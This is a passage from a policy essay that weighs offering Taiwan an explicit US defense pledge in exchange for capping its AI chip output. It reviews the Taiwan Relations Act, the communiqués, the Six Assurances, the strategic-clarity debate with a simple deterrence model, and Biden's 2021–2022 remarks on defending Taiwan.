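# Offering Taiwan an explicit US defense pledge in return for a cap on AI chip output

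## What the United States has promised Taiwan since 1979

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its own territory. The United States arms the island but does not say whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan is also home to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI accelerators, the chips specialized for training and running AI models. Governments that wanted to slow AI development could negotiate a chip output cap, an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much computing power in them, factories may produce in a period. A cap that excluded Taiwan would not cover most of the supply, so Taipei would have to consent, and it would want something in return for the lost business. Washington could offer an explicit promise of defense, which Taiwan has lacked since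 its treaty with the United States ended in 1980. No government has publicly proposed this exchange, and nobody seems to have advocated it in print, though its parts are familiar. The existing promises come first here because the value of a new pledge depends on what it adds to them.

### The position today

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June 2026 that US policy on Taiwan "is not changing," according to *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The US ambassador to Beijing said the same in September, the day after China's leader, Xi Jinping, met President Trump at the White House, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

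The president's remarks are harder to reconcile with that. Trump said that Xi had asked him in Beijing in May whether he would defend Taiwan, and that he had replied, "I don't talk about that." He added that only he knew the answer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) treats this as a departure from earlier administrations, which had let listeners infer at least some commitment to intervene against an unprovoked invasion. In a television interview on the same trip, Trump said he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war." He also said he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip." He still had not approved the package on November 19, when Xi warned him in Shenzhen of "great turbulence" if Washington mishandled Taiwan, as ABC News reported in *Xi tells Trump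 US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

Semiconductors already come up in these arguments. Trump has repeatedly alleged that Taiwan "stole" the industry from the United States. After the September summit, a senior Taiwanese diplomat argued instead that arming Taiwan serves the American national interest, partly because the island supplies the world with semiconductors (AsiaOne, *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The diplomat's argument is very different from an offer to make fewer chips in return for a pledge, but it does mean that a negotiator who linked security to chips would not surprise anyone in Taipei.

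### The Taiwan Relations Act

On January 1, 1979, the Carter administration recognized the government in Beijing and ended diplomatic relations with the one in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China. The administration sent Congress a bill to keep up unofficial ties with Taiwan. Members worried about Taiwan's security and added heavily to the bill. The resulting law, the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), is still the only one of Washington's basic Taiwan documents with the force of law.

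In Section 2 of the Taiwan Relations Act, Congress stated as US policy that establishing diplomatic relations with Beijing rested on the expectation that Taiwan's future would be decided peacefully. Any attempt to decide it by other means, "including by boycotts or embargoes," would threaten the peace of the Western Pacific and be "of grave concern to the United States." The mention of embargoes matters because China could try to cut off the island's trade without invading. Section 2 also makes it US policy to provide Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character" and to maintain America's own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island's security or its "social or economic system." This last clause requires the United States to remain able to fight for Taiwan, but does not oblige it to do so.

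Section 3 contains the instructions:

- Under 3(a), the United States "will make available" the weapons and services Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability."
- Under 3(b), the president and Congress decide what kind and how much, "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan."
- Under 3(c), the president must promptly tell Congress of any threat to Taiwan and any resulting danger to American interests. The president and Congress then "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action."

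The last clause comes closest to a defense commitment, but it only requires the president and Congress to decide how to respond. If they settled on sanctions or a stiff protest, they would comply as fully as if they sent the fleet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* and the Congressional Research Service both conclude that the Act does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan.

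Even the firmer duty to supply arms leaves the president some discretion. The Act says sales should be based "solely" on Taiwan's needs, which is hard to reconcile with a president who calls a weapons package a negotiating chip with China, or with Rubio's explanation in September that Washington balances every foreign sale against its own military needs. But section 3 sets no amounts or deadlines, so a president can wait. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (November 2026), Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk count the current delay as the fourth major disruption of sales in 21 years. The "solely" requirement also suggests why weapons would be a poor thing to offer in return for a chip cap. Washington would be demanding a concession for arms that the law already tells it to provide on the basis of need alone. A defense pledge avoids this problem because nothing in the Act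 entitles Taiwan to one.

Some smaller provisions of the Act would shape any deal. The Act requires nothing of Taiwan in return, so a pledge traded for limits on chips would be a different kind of arrangement. Its definition of "Taiwan" names the main island and the Pescadores but not Kinmen or Matsu, the small islands near the Chinese coast that Taipei also governs, so the drafters of a new pledge would have to decide whether to cover them. Because there are no embassies, Congress routed relations through a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, and a counterpart body on Taiwan's side. The secretary of state must send Congress the text of any agreement the Institute makes. If the president thinks publication would harm national security, the text goes in secret to both chambers' foreign affairs committees. These rules would apply to a chip agreement made through the Institute,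 so it would be difficult to keep one from Congress entirely.

### The three communiqués and the two versions of "one China"

Beijing prefers to base its arguments on three joint communiqués that it negotiated with Washington in 1972, 1978 and 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) sets out their main passages.

The United States and China issued the first communiqué during President Nixon's 1972 visit. The United States "acknowledges" in it that Chinese people on both sides of the strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. It said it "does not challenge that position" and restated its interest in a peaceful settlement. The 1978 communiqué set the terms for diplomatic relations. In it, the United States recognized the People's Republic as "the sole legal Government of China," but again only acknowledged "the Chinese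 position" that Taiwan is part of China.

To "acknowledge" a claim is to note that someone makes it. The Chinese text of 1972 uses *renshi*, "to be aware of," which is close to the English, but the 1978 text uses *chengren*, "to recognize," which implies agreement. *Beijing's "One China Principle" and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, calls the change deliberate mistranslation. Whatever the motive, each government can now cite a text that supports its own account of what they agreed.

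This disagreement has produced two similar phrases. The one-China principle is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the island's fate is therefore an internal matter. Under the one-China policy, Washington recognizes one Chinese government, takes no position on who owns Taiwan, opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, and expects a peaceful resolution. Richard Bush (2017) stressed in *A One-China Policy Primer* that the American policy contains more elements than the Chinese principle, including an interest in a peaceful process. A defense pledge is conceivable within the policy only because of that interest, since a government can object to the use of force over a disputed territory without taking a position on who owns it. Under Beijing's principle, Taiwan's ownership is not in dispute, and a foreign promise to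 defend the island is interference in China's affairs.

Small changes in wording matter. The United States has long said that it "does not support" independence for Taiwan. According to the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, Xi urged the United States to adhere to the "correct position" of *opposing* it. The administration has not commented on that account.

The third communiqué, of August 17, 1982, dealt with arms sales to Taiwan, which the negotiators had set aside in 1978. China affirmed "a fundamental policy of striving for" peaceful reunification. With that in mind, the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan, that sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading over time to "a final resolution." The United States interprets this statement as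 conditional on China's conduct, although the text alone looks like a promise to stop sales. According to the American Institute in Taiwan, an internal memorandum that President Reagan drafted the same day served as guidance on interpreting the communiqué and tied arms sales to the threat from China.

US arms sales have followed the American reading of the 1982 communiqué. The Congressional Research Service's defense briefing, also titled *Taiwan* (2026), lists more than $39 billion in government-to-government arms sales notified to Congress since 2015. That includes $11.1 billion announced on a single day in December 2025, the largest such announcement for Taiwan to date. Beijing still contests the American reading. Before the September summit, *Exclusive-China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard, 2026) reported that Xi was likely to invoke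 the communiqué, perhaps during a visit to the US National Archives.

### The Six Assurances

Taipei had expected the third communiqué. *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today* (Feldman 2007) describes increasingly tough talks between American and Chinese negotiators over arms sales through the first half of 1982. Alarm grew in Taiwan about what Washington might concede. On July 10, Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, cabled James Lilley, who ran the American Institute's office in Taipei, with talking points that Reagan had authorized. Lilley delivered them to Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, on July 14, a month before the communiqué came out.

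The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) prints the official texts. In the July version, Washington told Chiang that in its talks with Beijing:

1. it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
2. it had not agreed to consult Beijing in advance about those sales;
3. it had not agreed to any mediating role for the United States;
4. it had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
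5. it had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
6. it would never put pressure on Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Five of the six assurances describe what had happened in one set of talks, and only the last is a promise about the future. When Taiwan asked to publish the assurances, Secretary of State George Shultz sent a reworded version on August 17, on condition that nobody link it to Reagan. That version said the United States "will not" mediate, which added a second promise about the future. Shultz also wrote that Washington "has not altered its position" on sovereignty, without saying what the position was. Assistant Secretary John Holdridge included a third version in Senate testimony the same day. He did not call the statements assurances or mention that Chiang had already received them.

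For almost 38 years, Holdridge's testimony was the only official text available to the public, and people added to it. House resolutions in seven Congresses cited an assurance, found in none of the three versions, that the United States would not formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. The first Trump administration declassified both cables in 2020. David Stilwell, the State Department's top official for East Asia, announced the release in a speech, and Hong Kong Free Press' *US signals strengthening of relations with Taiwan* (2020) reported that Washington presented it as a response to Chinese threats.

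Legally, the assurances are statements by the executive branch, not a treaty, and Glaser and Munk note that Congress never codified them. Congress has often endorsed them, however. Both chambers passed resolutions in the 114th Congress (2015–2016) urging presidents to affirm them, and since 2017 Congress has passed 11 laws that mention them, nine of them annual defense authorization acts. Many of these provisions express only the "sense of Congress," which is not binding. Others state US policy, and one commits the government "to faithfully enforce" existing commitments to Taiwan consistent with the assurances. None of the 11 laws settles whether statements in the past tense govern what a president may do now.

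In May 2026, when asked about his talks with Xi on arms sales, Trump said the Reagan policy was "a long way" in the past. A month later, the State Department's Michael DeSombre said the president supported the assurances (Dewey Sim, 2026, *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). Rubio maintained that "we don't consult with the Chinese" on the sales. A bill before Congress, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would let legislators review any plan to pause or end arms sales, negotiate over them with Beijing, mediate over sovereignty, change the US position on it, or press Taiwan into talks.

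None of the 1982 texts has anything to do with chips, so applying them to a cap is a matter of inference. A deal between Washington and Taipei alone would disturb none of the six. But a worldwide cap would probably need China too, since China makes AI chips of its own, and then several of them come into play. The sixth is the most exposed. If Washington pushed Taipei into talks with Beijing over production quotas, it would run into the one assurance that looks forward in all three versions. A defender of the plan could reply that Reagan's officials had talks about unification in mind, but none of the versions limits the subject. The third would be next, if American diplomats carried quota offers between the two sides. (The pending bill is narrower on this point, because it covers mediation only over sovereignty.)

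In return for signing, Beijing would most likely ask for concessions on US arms sales to Taiwan. Bargaining over those sales would conflict with the second assurance, and agreeing to an end date for them would conflict with the first. Letting Beijing sign for Taiwan could conflict with the fifth, because Washington would have gone a long way toward accepting Beijing's claim to the island. Writing a defense pledge into the Taiwan Relations Act would revise the act, but this is less of a problem under the fourth assurance, which was about revisions agreed with Beijing, and Taiwan would be unlikely to object to a revision in its favor.

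### Ambiguity and clarity

Strategic ambiguity is the practice of not saying in advance whether the United States would fight if China attacked Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act allows this because it requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist but not to use it, and presidents have generally declined to say what they would do. Under the proposed alternative, strategic clarity, the United States would state in advance that it would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. Any explicit statement, law or treaty that did this would be a defense pledge.

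Supporters of ambiguity say it deters Beijing, which has to plan for the possibility that an invasion means war with the United States. They say it also gives Taipei, which cannot count on rescue, reason to spend more on its own defense and to avoid provoking China, above all by declaring formal independence. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the traditional stance implies that Washington might well intervene if it judged that Beijing had started the fight, but might not if it blamed Taipei. Trump raised the concern that Taipei might provoke China in May, when he complained that Taiwan's leaders were heading for independence because "they figure they have a United States behind them."

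A defense pledge given in exchange for a chip cap would give Beijing less reason to hope, and Taipei less reason to fear, that the United States would stay out of a war over Taiwan. Whatever restraint that fear now places on Taipei would have to come from something else, most obviously conditions in the pledge. For instance, Washington could promise to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack but exclude a war that followed a declaration of independence.

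The United States could commit explicitly to defending Taiwan without changing its position on who owns it. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* recommends keeping the one-China policy and replacing only the ambiguity. Washington would still acknowledge Beijing's claim in the words it used in 1978, but would announce that it was willing to fight anyone who tried to impose that claim by force.

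## Arguments for and against pledging in advance to defend Taiwan

The current debate over strategic clarity began on September 2, 2020, when *Foreign Affairs* published "American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous." Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote it with David Sacks, a researcher there (not the investor of the same name who advised President Trump on AI). They argued that a promise to defend Taiwan would help prevent a war, and their critics replied that it could start one. The disagreement matters to a chip deal because Taiwan would be limiting its chip output in return for the pledge. If the critics are right, Taipei would give up chip sales and end up in more danger than before.

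### What Haass and Sacks proposed

Haass and Sacks wanted Washington to say that it "would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan," which Responsible Statecraft (2021) quoted in a hostile reply. "Any" use of force could include a blockade or the seizure of a small island, but the United States could "respond" without going to war. President George W. Bush kept similar flexibility in 2001, when he said the United States would do "whatever it took to help Taiwan defend herself." Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Bringing Clarity to “Ambiguity” on Taiwan* (2020) pointed out that this need not mean sending American troops. If Taipei were capping its AI chip output in return for a pledge, it would presumably insist on more specific wording.

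Their main reason for abandoning ambiguity was that China had changed. Sacks restated the case in a February 2026 interview with Tin Pak of the *Jackson School Journal of International Studies*. For decades, he said, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was largely a ground force that could not have taken Taiwan. Chinese leaders also cared more about access to American investment and the world economy. Under Xi, China has become stronger and more willing to take risks, and US intelligence agencies believe that Xi has told the PLA to be able to take the island by 2027. Sacks therefore prefers "deterrence through certainty" to ambiguity.

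Responsible Statecraft credited ambiguity with helping to keep the peace in East Asia for two generations and called clarity "a solution in search of a problem." But in Sacks's view, deterrence worked "almost by default" because China had no real option to attack. Both explanations fit the decades of peace, so that record does not settle the argument.

Haass and Sacks put limits on the pledge. They would keep the one-China policy, accept any peaceful settlement that Taiwan's people agreed to, and make the pledge conditional on Taiwan not declaring independence. Haass (2021), in *The U.S. is caught in a foreign policy triangle over Taiwan*, explained the last condition by distinguishing two kinds of war. He argued that the United States can deter a "war of choice" to conquer Taiwan because such a war could put the Communist Party's hold on power at risk. But if Taiwan declared independence,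 or Washington recognized it as a sovereign state, many on the mainland would see an invasion as a "war of necessity." Haass wanted American policy to deter the first kind of war without causing the second.

### A simple model of Beijing's choice

A short calculation shows where the two sides part. Let q be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would fight. Let W be the value to Beijing of taking Taiwan if the Americans stay out, L its loss if they fight, and S the value of waiting, which includes the hope of unification later. Beijing attacks if the average result of attacking is better than waiting:

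(1 − q)W − qL > S

Solving for q gives:

q < (W − S) / (W + L)

Beijing attacks if it thinks the chance of American intervention is below the threshold on the right-hand side, and waits if it thinks the chance is higher. Suppose that W is 100 and L is 150. All the numbers used with the model here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Case | q | S | Value of attacking | Threshold | Result |
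|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.3 | 20 | 25 | 0.32 | Beijing attacks |
| Pledge; waiting keeps its value | 0.5 | 20 | −25 | 0.32 | Beijing waits |
| Pledge; waiting looks hopeless | 0.5 | −40 | −25 | 0.56 | Beijing attacks |

In the last case Beijing expects to lose by attacking, but it attacks anyway because it expects to lose more by waiting.

A pledge makes attacking less attractive by the rise in q multiplied by (W + L), which here is 0.2 × 250, or 50 points. If it also makes waiting less attractive by more than 50 points, as in the last row, where S falls by 60, Beijing is more tempted to attack. The model also fits Haass's two kinds of war. In a war of necessity, S is below −L and the threshold is above 1, so no pledge can deter Beijing, which attacks even if it is certain that the United States will fight.

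In March 2026, two research institutes, Brookings and the RAND Corporation, published five papers on Taiwan policy that cover most current positions. *Cross-Strait crossroads*, the overview by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues, concludes that supporters of clarity and defenders of ambiguity differ mainly in their assumptions about how Beijing interprets American signals. They expect the debate to stay unresolved until there is better evidence on that question. In the model's terms, supporters of clarity think a pledge would raise q a lot and barely change S, while defenders of ambiguity expect a small rise in q and a large fall in S.

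### What waiting is worth to Beijing

In *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, Kharis Templeman gives the fullest explanation of why a pledge might lower S. The Communist Party has ruled the mainland for 75 years without controlling Taiwan, and Templeman thinks it can tolerate the island's practical autonomy. But he thinks it could not accept permanently losing any chance of unification, which would threaten its survival in power. He argues that Beijing would interpret a formal American guarantee as that permanent loss, so the guarantee "would likely trigger the reaction it is intended to prevent."

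This argument has a gap. A promise to resist an attack would still allow Taiwan to join China voluntarily, and Haass and Sacks want Washington to say so. But Templeman's figures on Taiwanese opinion suggest why this might not reassure Beijing. Almost nobody in Taiwan wants unification on the terms Beijing has offered, and only 5 to 10 percent want unification with "China" at some point in the future. About 40 percent would support it if the mainland became a democracy with similar living standards, but the Chinese Communist Party is not seeking that outcome. If Taiwan will not join freely, Beijing has to rely on pressure, and a believable pledge would take away the most serious form of pressure, the threat of attack.

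Matthew Turpin, who was the National Security Council's China director in Trump's first term, wrote the Brookings paper in favor of clarity. He expects successful deterrence to push China further toward economic coercion, cyberattacks and political interference. Beijing would therefore still have other methods to use while it waited, but Turpin also thinks they are unlikely to win it Taiwan, which somewhat supports Templeman's point. His better answer is that clarity need not be permanent. A conditional US offer to return to ambiguity would give Beijing a reason to wait, and Turpin says returning might be wise if Beijing removed some of the forces that threaten the island, stopped its coercion and negotiated in good faith.

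Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund has disagreed with Haass and Sacks since she replied in *Foreign Affairs* to their first article. In early 2024, she, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in the same magazine that Washington and Taipei were doing too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) responded in *Scared Strait* but accepted that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats. In the model, threats raise the cost of attacking and assurances keep S from falling.

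The two sides also disagree about how much Beijing now values waiting. At the panel that launched the five papers, transcribed in Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026), Glaser noted that Xi had tied unification to a national revival due by 2049, when he will be 96. He has had years to bring that date forward and has not. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, said that Xi must think his strategy of slow coercion is working fairly well. If S is 60 rather than 20, the threshold is only 0.16, and a q of 0.3 deters Beijing without a pledge. Turpin sees growing evidence that coercion is failing, and he fears that Beijing will eventually notice. In that case, S will fall whatever Washington does, and ambiguity will become more dangerous each year.

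### What Beijing already expects

Glaser told the panel that the PLA has long assumed the United States would intervene. She therefore saw little chance that China would miscalculate, and little need for a pledge to prevent it. Turpin agreed that Beijing probably expects intervention, but saw this as a point in favor of a pledge. If there is "relatively little ambiguity" left in Beijing's mind, he argued, removing it should not provoke much of a reaction.

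In the model, Glaser's two main objections seem to be in some tension. Suppose that Beijing's estimate, q, is already 0.7 and a pledge would raise it to 0.8. The pledge adds little deterrence, as she says, but it is also less likely to provoke an attack, because Beijing already expects an attack to go badly. S would have to fall from 20 to below −100 before Beijing attacked. Even a fall that large may be believable to anyone who thinks losing Taiwan for good would threaten the party's survival. Otherwise, the danger of provocation is greatest when Beijing's present estimate is low, which is also when a pledge could do the most good.

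Nobody outside Beijing knows how likely Xi thinks the United States is to fight for Taiwan. An army usually plans for the worst case, so the PLA's preparations to fight Americans do not reveal his estimate. Sacks fears that once Xi has an invasion force he trusts, he will "convince himself" that the United States will stay out. Glaser added that her own assessment could change. Trump's remarks about not wanting to fight a distant war came two months after the panel. If they lowered Beijing's estimate, a pledge now could raise it more, but they would also make a pledge from Trump harder to believe.

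### Whether a pledge would embolden Taipei

If Taiwan's leaders felt safe enough to move toward independence, they would lower S themselves. Ambiguity was originally meant, in part, to prevent this, and Brookings' *Should the United States change its policies toward Taiwan?* still recommends staying noncommittal about war partly "to deter Taiwan from rash action."

Sacks calls the worry that a pledge would encourage Taiwan to declare independence "a bit of a red herring." He says Taiwanese voters understand that China would probably attack if the island declared independence, whatever the United States had promised, and that few of them want independence immediately. Templeman's survey figures support this only in part. He puts support for independence, now or later, at 20 to 30 percent, but says about 70 percent would favor it if it did not lead to war. A pledge that convinced the Taiwanese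 public that China would never dare to attack would therefore remove the main limit on support for independence. Sacks could reply that no promise would be that convincing, which is probably true as long as the pledge excludes a war that follows a declaration of independence.

The exclusion would need careful drafting, because a government can move toward independence without declaring it. Glaser listed China's clearest red lines as a formal change to Taiwan's constitution or name, American diplomatic recognition, and probably a revived nuclear weapons program. Taipei controls the first and last, so a pledge could name them as acts that would void it. Washington would have to keep its own promise about recognition.

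Polling casts doubt on another fear, that Taiwan would spend less on its own defense if it could count on American help. According to Templeman, Taiwanese who are confident that the United States would come to their aid are far more willing to support higher defense spending, longer conscription and armed resistance. Hass and colleagues warn that doubts about Washington can lead Taiwan to invest less in its defense, which makes it harder to defend and so increases the doubts. People who trust the United States may also differ in other ways, including which party they vote for, so the surveys do not prove that a pledge would raise spending. Still, they make it difficult to argue that uncertainty about American help keeps Taiwan's defense effort up.

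### Promises and military capability

The Diplomat's *‘Strategic Clarity’ Won’t Solve the United States’ Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) replied to Haass and Sacks that an open commitment will mean little unless the United States can certainly carry it out. Supporters of clarity do not really dispute this. Turpin's paper says Chinese leaders must believe both that American forces could stop them at an acceptable cost and that American politicians would be willing to use those forces. A pledge addresses only the second belief.

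In the model, capability is part of L, the loss China would suffer in a war with the United States. If Beijing thought American forces were weak and put L at 50 instead of 150, the threshold would rise to 0.53. A pledge that raised q to 0.5 would then fail even if waiting kept its full value. If Beijing believed it could beat the Americans with few losses, L would turn negative, and even the certainty of American intervention might not deter it.

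Analysts disagree about how capable the US military still is. Turpin thinks the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East has shown that new weapons favor the defender. An invading force has to gather its ships and troops in one place, where surveillance can find them and missiles can hit them. Kavanagh cites the administration's own 2025 National Security Strategy, which admits that without help from allies, the American military cannot maintain the forces to deter China along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

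Turpin and Sacks argue that the way to get that help is to be clear about defending Taiwan. The United States can no longer deter China alone, and Turpin says that allies are reluctant to plan in detail for a war that Washington may not join. Sacks reports that allied governments now ask why they should be clearer than the United States. With a firm commitment, Washington and Tokyo could set up joint command systems and supply lines. If those preparations raised L to 250, the threshold in the hopeless case would fall from 0.56 to 0.40, and the pledge that failed before would deter China.

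Glaser told the panel that the allies want the opposite. She said that they would plan with Washington but want to decide for themselves when the time comes, and that a firm American promise would limit their choices. The two accounts may describe different governments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has already suggested that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, while South Korea has traditionally seen its role in such a war as deterring North Korea.

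### How clarity could speed up a crisis

Beijing would hear the pledge years before any additional allied planning and weapons it brought could arrive. Kavanagh made this point to the panel in March 2026, when the war with Iran was using up American munitions. If Washington announced that it would definitely defend Taiwan, she asked, why would China not decide that this was "the perfect time" to attack? Sacks, who is worried about the same shortages, told Pak that the war had consumed Tomahawk missiles, air defense interceptors and long-range anti-ship missiles needed to defend Taiwan, and that replacing them would take a long time.

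*Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris 2024), a US Army War College monograph, makes the most thorough case against relying on American threats. McKinney and Harris are more alarmed about the danger of war than most supporters of clarity. They judge a major invasion within ten years likely, putting the probability near the top of a range from 51 to 80 percent. Only 10 percent of specialists in a survey they cite thought one likely. They argue that China has less and less reason to hold back because the "one China" formulas no longer reconcile the three governments' positions, China's economy is slowing, it is losing its place in the global semiconductor supply chain as the United States brings production home, and its military window for a successful attack is closing.

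Harris and McKinney describe strategic clarity as a new version of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be ruined. The threat is hard to believe because, once China had attacked, an American president would have to choose between breaking a promise and fighting a nuclear power over an island that the United States does not recognize as a country. They say that American threats may always have this problem, and that Washington cannot easily make them more credible quickly. In *US clarity with China is a dangerous mistake*, they conclude that clarity is unlikely to work and could set off a third world war.

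Together, their points imply that if Beijing thinks it is running out of time to take Taiwan, and an American pledge will become believable only after several years of preparation, then announcing the pledge gives Beijing a reason to attack before those preparations are finished. In the model, such a pledge lowers S at once but barely raises q. If q rose only from 0.3 to 0.35, the pledge would still deter an attack if S stayed at 20, but it would fail if S fell below 12.5. Sacks replies that President Biden's remarks about defending Taiwan did not lead to an attack, though a few spoken remarks are a weaker test than a formal pledge.

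McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan do most of the deterring itself, with several kinds of deterrent working together. They also want Taipei and Washington to make keeping the peace more attractive to Beijing, which amounts to raising S. A pledge could still fit this strategy if Washington made its military preparations before announcing it. That order would be awkward in a chip deal, because Taipei would want the pledge by the time it cut its output.

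### Ruling out a war

Some critics of ambiguity want Washington to promise that it will not fight. In *A strategy for staying out*, Kavanagh argues that Taiwan is not a vital American interest and that a war over it would be ruinous even if the United States won. Each side could lose tens or hundreds of thousands of people, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. The world economy could lose tens of trillions of dollars, and the war could turn nuclear. She wants the United States to move its forces away from Okinawa and northern Luzon, make more chips at home, keep selling Taiwan weapons, and then state that American troops will not defend it.

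This is a recent change of mind. Kavanagh and Wertheim (2025) had written in *Kavanagh and Wertheim respond* that announcing such a policy would be a mistake and that Washington should remain ambiguous. Michael Swaine (2025) of the Quincy Institute, another think tank that favors restraint, would keep ambiguity in the short to medium term while preparing for a policy that rules out direct intervention. Swaine calls that policy "strategic clarity," the phrase Haass and Sacks used for the opposite policy.

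Ruling out intervention sets q at zero, so Beijing attacks whenever W is greater than S, and in the example W is five times as large. To prevent an attack, the policy would have to lower W or raise S until W was no longer greater. Kavanagh thinks it could narrow the gap. Taiwan might build enough missiles and drones to inflict heavy losses on an invading force even without American help, which would lower W, and China might grow more patient once it no longer feared losing the island. But she doubts that Taiwan has the money or political will for such a buildup, and she admits that Beijing might take the opportunity to attack.

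Turpin told Kavanagh on the panel that Washington had taken this approach to Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, when it made clear to Vladimir Putin that it would not intervene. Kavanagh replied that the United States had been trying to stay out of a war with Russia rather than to deter one. Her reply shows that she is judging policies by a different standard from the model's, which covers only Beijing's decision to attack and leaves out the harm a war would do to the United States. Staying out could make an attack more likely and still be the better policy for Americans. Hass and colleagues raise the objection that the same reasoning could apply to other places along the first island chain, so its supporters need to say where they would draw the line.

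### Deterring an attack without a pledge

Glaser would leave open whether the United States would fight to defend Taiwan, but would be explicit about the other consequences of an attack. She said that after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, Washington quickly let Beijing know that the relationship would recover. She wants it instead to tell Xi directly that an attack on Taiwan would damage relations beyond repair, and to prepare sanctions and export controls with a coalition of other countries. Michael Mazarr, in *Countering China’s adventurism over Taiwan*, recommends a similar middle course, in which the United States reserves the right to intervene but concentrates on arming Taiwan and on ways to punish China without fighting it.

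Measures like these reduce W, because taking Taiwan is worth less if China loses much of its foreign trade as a result. If W fell from 100 to 60 and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to 0.19, and Beijing would wait even with q at 0.3. This would achieve the pledge's purpose without raising q. The threat to cut off trade has its own credibility problem, since doing so would also hurt the countries that impose the cutoff, but they would find it easier to carry out than a threat of war. These measures might also lower S somewhat, because Beijing strongly objects to other countries' involvement in what it considers a domestic matter.

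Templeman argues that Washington should explain its interests in Taiwan more clearly but keep its military intentions vague. He recommends continuing training and arms sales, making fewer symbolic gestures such as visits by senior officials, and giving assurances that the United States will not oppose a peaceful and voluntary union. He warns that talk of Taiwan as a bargaining chip between Washington and Beijing damages American credibility on the island. Taipei could easily see a proposal to trade its security for production limits the same way. Templeman also says the semiconductor trade helps make the American interest in Taiwan convincing. A cap that shrank this trade would weaken one of Beijing's reasons to believe the pledge.

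## Biden's statements on defending Taiwan and what followed them

Between August 2021 and September 2022, President Biden publicly said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan. Each time, officials in his administration said that policy had not changed. This episode is the closest the United States has come to trying strategic clarity, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence of how Beijing and the Taiwanese public would react to a defense pledge.

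### The statements and the denials

Biden made the first remark in an interview with ABC's George Stephanopoulos on August 18, 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. ABC broadcast it the next day. Stephanopoulos said China was already telling Taiwan that it could not count on the Americans. Biden replied that the United States had made "a sacred commitment to Article Five," the mutual defense clause of the NATO treaty, and would respond to an attack on a NATO ally. He added, "Same with Japan, same with South Korea, same with-- Taiwan," according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *Interview with George Stephanopoulos of ABC News* (2021). An official in Washington then said that Taiwan policy had not changed, Reuters (2021) reported, and analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post considered the remark a misstatement. The Chinese government seemed content not to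 pursue the matter. At the regular press conference of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on August 20, 2021, the spokesperson Hua Chunying noted that some media had suggested "a slip of the tongue," then repeated that Taiwan was part of China.

Two months later, on October 21, a student at a CNN town hall in Baltimore asked Biden how he would keep up with China's military and whether he could "vow to protect Taiwan." Biden said, "Yes and yes." The moderator, Anderson Cooper, then asked whether the United States would come to Taiwan's defense if China attacked. "Yes, we have a commitment to do that," Biden said, according to the American Presidency Project. A White House spokesperson later said that the Taiwan Relations Act guided the defense relationship and that the United States would continue to support Taiwan's self-defense, according to DW's *Biden: US would defend Taiwan if attacked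 by China*. Wang Wenbin said at the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference on October 22, 2021, that nobody should expect China to make "any compromise or trade-offs" on its sovereignty.

The third exchange took place in Tokyo on May 23, 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2022), Biden began with the standard position, that policy toward Taiwan "has not changed at all." A reporter then pointed out that he had kept American forces out of Ukraine and asked whether he was "willing to get involved militarily to defend Taiwan."

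"Yes," Biden said. The reporter checked: "You are?" He answered, "That's the commitment we made."

The White House said that Biden had "reiterated our One China Policy" and the commitment to peace in the strait, according to Meyer (2022) in *Fortune*. Beijing protested more sharply this time. Wang expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on May 23, 2022. When a reporter asked him the next day about Biden's insistence that nothing had changed, he accused Washington of "racking its brains to play with words," according to the text published by 1lurer (2022), an Armenian news site.

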